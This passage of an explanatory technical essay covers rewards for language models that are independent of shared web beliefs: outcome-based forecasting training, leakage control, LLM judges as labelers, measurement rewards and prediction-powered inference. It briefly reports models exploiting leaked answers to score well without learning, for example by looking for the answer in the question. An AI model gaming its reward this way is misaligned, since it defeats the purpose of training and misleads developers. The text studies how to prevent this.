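| Resolved forecasts | Wrong or overconfident probabilities for public events | Days to years; cheap per question | Leaked outcomes; market prices used as labels; a language model that decides what happened |
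| Laboratory measurements | False claims about physical effects | Under a second for a computer chip, years for a clinical trial; often expensive | A model's predictions replace the measurements |
| Later consequences for users | Advice that sounds good but turns out badly | Weeks to years; many users never report back | A model simulates the consequences |
| Expert labels made with access to evidence | Factual errors, including common misconceptions | Hours or days; high cost per label | Experts answer from memory or ask a language model |
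| User approval | Tone, length and other matters of the user's own taste | Immediate and almost free | Users approve of claims they already believe |

The reliability of a label can depend on the question as well as the source. Users know best whether they want shorter answers, but their approval of an answer about arthritis is weak evidence that it is correct. Experts can also be wrong when they lack evidence, as were the teachers who believed in learning styles. Text can even affect outcomes. If enough articles predict that a bank will fail, its customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

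### Training on resolved forecasts

The best-developed use of outcomes as rewards is forecasting. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model, a Qwen network tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question and wrote a probability p. Its reward was the negative Brier score,

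$$R = -(p-y)^2,$$

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.9 earns −0.01 if the event happens and −0.81 if it doesn't.

If the event's real chance, given the evidence, is q, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q).$$

The forecast affects only the first term, so the best forecast is p = q. Scoring rules with this property are called proper. A reward model fitted to preference labels learns the odds of raters' choices. This reward instead teaches the odds of events, so a forecast doesn't score better for matching a belief that is common on the web.

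The team tested the models on 1,265 later questions. The table gives the average squared error, counting each missing forecast as an error of 0.25, and the calibration error, which is the typical gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
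| Trained without reward rescaling (modified GRPO) | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always predicting 50% would score 0.25. Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the starting model and the market. The last two trained models also learned from about 100,000 automatically generated questions. A model trained with ReMax on only the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199.

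In a simulation, the ReMax model placed one-share bets on every question, spent $433 and made a profit of $52. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market was undecided, with prices between 40% and 60%. This suggests that the model had some information the market prices didn't reflect. It is weaker evidence that anyone could earn this return, because the trades were hypothetical and assumed a cost of one cent each.

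### How a training algorithm can spoil a good reward

An independent reward doesn't help if the training algorithm distorts it, and GRPO can do this when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues found that with this division, 39.3% of forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, many at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were in those ranges, but that model sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. The team added penalties for such text when it trained on the larger set of questions.

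Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, worked out why the division matters. For large groups of forecasts based on the same evidence, it replaces the real probability q(k) of each outcome k with a different target:

$$\tilde q(k) = \frac{q(k)/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q(j)/\sigma_j}.$$

σₖ is the standard deviation of the rewards that the group's forecasts would earn if outcome k occurred. The formula leaves out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the real chance of rain is 0.8 and the forecasts cluster around 0.8. Under the Brier score, the rewards vary four times as much if it stays dry as if it rains, so the target becomes 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2/4), or about 0.94. As the forecasts rise towards 0.94, the imbalance grows and the target moves closer to 1. In the experiments, removing the division by σₖ improved the probabilities and hardly changed how often the top choice was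 right.

### Keeping the future out of the data

A model that has already seen an outcome can earn a high reward without learning to forecast. Turtel and colleagues therefore trained on the questions once, in chronological order, and tested only on forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved. They also used OpenAI's o3 to find test questions whose headlines contained later information, and removed them.

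Another leak came from the choice of questions. If a question asks whether something will happen before December and resolves in June, the event almost certainly happened. To prevent this leak, the team kept only test questions that were originally due to close before the team built the dataset.

Leaked answers in training data can make a model worse as well as inflate its score. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models turn about 248,000 news articles into short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. After the team removed the leaks, the same training improved its forecasting.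 They also took background articles from fixed monthly archives, because live web pages change after publication, and used none from the month before an outcome.

Pretraining is harder to control. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. They state that every event came after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3 has no official cutoff and that its weights date from April 2025, so its training text could include some of those events. *AlphaBet* avoids this problem by using only events after the public release of its starting model.

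The surest way to prevent a model from looking up an outcome is to wait for the outcome until after the model has answered. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) uses questions that resolve only after the model has finished its training attempts. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a daily cycle. At 20:00, a model searches the web and forecasts events due the next day. At 20:30 the next evening, a program collects the outcomes, calculates the rewards and updates the model. After eight days, with up to 500 questions a day, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had generally become more accurate and better calibrated.

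On average, 35.65% of the questions had no retrievable outcome the next evening, and the team discarded them. Training therefore favours events whose outcomes are settled and reported quickly, which are probably not the ones people most need help with.

### Who decides what happened

A person or model still has to label each event, and the labeler's errors can be correlated with those of the model being trained. In *Future-as-Label*, Gemini-2.5-Flash, another language model, read later articles and decided whether each event had occurred. Turtel and colleagues argue that its errors add only noise because it never sees the forecasts. That is true of random errors, but if Gemini and the policy both tend to treat an announced merger as a completed one, training will push the policy toward predicting that mergers go through.

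Results nevertheless improved on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. The much larger Qwen3-235B scored 0.211 and 0.191.

Chandak and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during training only to judge whether the policy's short answer meant the same as the answer from the article. The policy was also a Qwen3 model, but a false belief shared by both models is unlikely to affect a comparison of two names. Manual checks found the grading at least 95% accurate.

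Market prices are a weaker substitute for outcomes because they reflect what traders believe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses them as its ground truth. If traders and web writers share a misconception, a price is not an independent label. A later note to the paper reports that 0.8% of the news summaries given to the model contained the current price or a close match. In *FutureWorld*, the reward came from real outcomes, but the models could find betting odds through their searches. They might have improved partly by learning to copy those odds, and the experiment did not separate this from better reasoning.

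### What forecasting rewards correct

Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, which comes from not finding the relevant evidence, and a reporting gap, which comes from stating the wrong probability for the evidence found. Earlier training mostly addressed the reporting gap, because developers supplied the articles. *AlphaBet* also trains a model to search, and has it forecast the same event on several dates.

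On 230 events with several possible outcomes, the share of correct top choices rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. This score adds up the errors over all the outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the earlier figures. Giving every outcome equal probability would have scored 0.771. Swapping the evidence that the trained and untrained models had gathered showed that both gaps had shrunk.

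Calibration tends to improve more reliably than accuracy. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training on about 2,100 questions cut a small Qwen model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. The trained model also beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the main score, but its 0.002 lead on 265 questions is too small to show that it forecasts better.

Better calibration can carry over to ordinary factual questions. The model that Chandak and colleagues trained on news was better calibrated on SimpleQA and on two tests of science and general knowledge, none of which involve forecasting. Better calibration doesn't correct a wrong answer, but a model that gives the arthritis answer with 20% confidence can at least mark that answer as uncertain.

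The reward has to make such guesses worthwhile. The researchers' version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer with confidence c, and −c² for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer scores 0.19 and a wrong one scores −0.01, so the model has little incentive to look for a good guess. Trained on this score alone, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Adding a full point for a right answer cut that to about 4% and raised accuracy.

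None of these experiments tested whether training on outcomes removes misconceptions that the base model shares with reward models. Most questions were about politics, sport, business and prices, topics on which the web contains more uncertainty than widely accepted falsehoods. To use outcome training on the knuckle question, a developer would have to collect forecasts about new medical studies and then wait for the results.

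### Measurements as rewards

Some physical measurements are quick to make. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to predict how fast code will run on a graphics chip. Given a reference program, a proposed replacement and the type of chip, the model assigns probabilities to eight ranges of speed-up. Running the code on the chip gives the correct answer.

The main reward is for naming the right range. One additional reward uses the Brier score, and another accounts for the order of the ranges by comparing cumulative probabilities. If the true range is the fifth, the Brier score penalizes a model equally for putting all its probability on the fourth range or on the first, while the ordered score gives errors of 1 and 4, respectively.

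Chip timings are clearly independent of the shared data. Even if every programming forum recommended a trick that slows code down, timing the code would still show the slowdown. A developer can also repeat these timings thousands of times a day. Chemistry experiments use up materials and treatment trials need patients, so rewards from either would be far scarcer.

The forecaster is meant to replace some of the measurements, which can reintroduce dependence. While the chip times every program, the measurements reveal the model's errors. Once the model's predictions determine which programs are run on the chip, a fast program that the model wrongly expects to be slow may never be timed, and the error would then go uncorrected.

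### Approval now and consequences later

Advice may please a user at first and harm them later. Suppose a shop's assistant tells a customer that a cheap camera works underwater. The customer rates the conversation highly, then ruins the camera by using it underwater on holiday. A rating given after the holiday would have trained the assistant differently, even though the customer's tastes had not changed.

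*RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tries to get ratings that reflect an answer's consequences without waiting for them to happen. Evaluators see a simulation of those consequences before they judge the answer. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, training on these ratings gave users better results than training on immediate feedback, and user satisfaction stayed high. The benefit also carried over to some tasks not used in training.

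Simulating the consequences removes one source of error, the rater's ignorance of them, but makes the rating depend on the simulator's accuracy. In a shop, a simulator needs only the product's real specifications. For medical advice, a simulator built from a language model might show someone who cracks their knuckles developing arthritis, and the evaluator would then reward that misconception more confidently than before. *RLHS* acknowledges that long chains of cause and effect may be too complex for a simple simulation. Asking real users months later would avoid relying on a simulator, but only some would reply, and they could not always tell whether the advice had caused the result.

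### The case for grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue generally for rewards based on outcomes in the world. They expect a new generation of agents to acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience instead of human data. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's earlier claim that the biggest advances in AI have come from computation and learning, with little built-in human knowledge.

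Grounded rewards, which come from what happens after an agent acts, are central to this view. A rater who judges a plan before anyone has tried it can reward only what already looks good. In the most general form of the shared-error problem, a better plan looks wrong to every rater, the base model has learned from people who would agree with them, and only trying the plan can show its value.

But outcomes don't settle questions of value. Blood pressure readings can show whether an exercise plan works, but not how much pleasure a person should give up for it. Nor can any measurement show whether the reward model that preferred "Love" was better than the one that preferred "Freedom". Someone has to choose which outcomes to measure and how much weight to give each. If a developer leaves that choice to users' approval or to a language model, the definition of the reward will contain the same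 biases as before.

A personal essay, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, accepts the need for signals from real outcomes but objects that reinforcement learning leaves out one of the main ways people learn, from one another through language. This matters here because people usually learn what others care about by being told. The objection limits the argument for grounded rewards but doesn't defeat it, because many disagreements about what to do depend partly on facts that an outcome could settle.

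### A small audit and a large set of cheap judgements

Independent labels are usually too slow or expensive to collect for every answer. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few of these labels with many cheap judgements from a model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that the resulting confidence intervals are valid whatever model supplies the judgements.

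Suppose an LLM judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts then audit a random 400 of them and pass 70%. Compared with the experts, the judge wrongly passed 14% of the audited answers and wrongly failed 4%. It was therefore too generous by 10 points, and the corrected estimate is 80 − 10 = 70%. In symbols, with s for an expert's verdict (1 or 0), s̃ for the judge's, n audited answers and N others,

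$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j - \tilde s_j).$$

The first term is precise but biased, and the second estimates the bias. The difference s − s̃ is −1 for 14% of answers, +1 for 4% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.18 − 0.10² = 0.17. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{0.16}{9600} + \frac{0.17}{400} \approx 0.00044,$$

which gives a standard error of about 2.1 points. The audit alone has a variance of 0.21/400 and a standard error of 2.3 points. Nearly 10,000 judgements have improved the precision about as much as 75 more expert labels would have. The judge's uncorrected figure has a standard error of only 0.4 points, but it is 10 points too high.

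Weighting the judge's part of the estimate by a factor λ can make the estimate more precise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. The best weight in this example is 0.6, which lowers the standard error to 1.9 points.

The guarantee holds only if the audited answers are a random sample and the experts are right. If the experts share the judge's misconception, the two agree, so the measured bias is zero and the correction leaves the error in place.

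### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many expert labels a judge can save at best. They proved that, with a random sample of right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased estimate can do better than multiply the effective size of the audit by

$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the expert's and the judge's verdicts. The result assumes that the method looks only at the verdicts and not at the questions. In the example, ρ² is about 0.30, so even unlimited judgements would make 400 labels worth no more than about 570.

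Their main theorem concerns judges that are no better than the model they evaluate. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are correct, and a the share of verdicts on which the judge and the expert agree. If 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels.

A judge's rate of agreement with experts is a poor measure of its value. Suppose a model is right on 95% of questions and the judge agrees with the experts 95% of the time. If the judge catches every error but wrongly flags an equal number of correct answers, ρ² is 0.47 and each expert label counts as 1.9 labels. A judge that passes every answer also agrees with the experts 95% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong.

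The audit of 400 answers doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because the judge agreed with the experts on 82% of answers and the model was right on 70%. Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit of 2/ε for a judge whose error rate is ε times the model's. Here ε is 18/30, so the limit is 3.3, well above the actual factor of 1.4.

In tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on comparisons of chatbot answers, the factor was almost always below 2. When judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the only exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting a judge express its confidence raised the factor a little. The factor can be larger where checking is much easier than answering, or where a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge.

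### From measuring a model to training it

A limit on evaluation doesn't directly apply to training, because evaluation estimates one average, while training depends on which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Subtracting 10 points from every score gives the right average but doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the tuned policy stays the same. The judge wrongly passed about 1,340 of the 9,600 answers that the experts did not see, and the correction doesn't identify them, so a policy trained on the judge's verdicts would learn from all of these errors.

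The correction also goes out of date as the policy changes. Suppose the judge passes 90% of the tuned policy's answers, but experts would pass only 65%. The old correction would put the expert pass rate at 80%, so a developer would need a new audit to notice the decline.

A few labels can still achieve more in training than the factor of two suggests. A reward model that learns a general rule from 400 labels can apply it to thousands of other answers. The small sets of rewritten examples that reduced the preference for jargon and length worked this way. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only unbiased estimates of an average from verdicts alone. How many trusted labels a training run needs depends on how well the reward model generalises from them, and an unrelated misconception may need its own labels.

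If a misconception affects one answer in 200, a random audit of 400 answers has about a 13% chance of missing it. Sending experts only the answers on which models disagree can save labels and helps find errors that some of the models avoid. But models can be unanimous and wrong, as Kohli's nine judges sometimes were. To find shared errors, experts also have to check answers that every model accepts.
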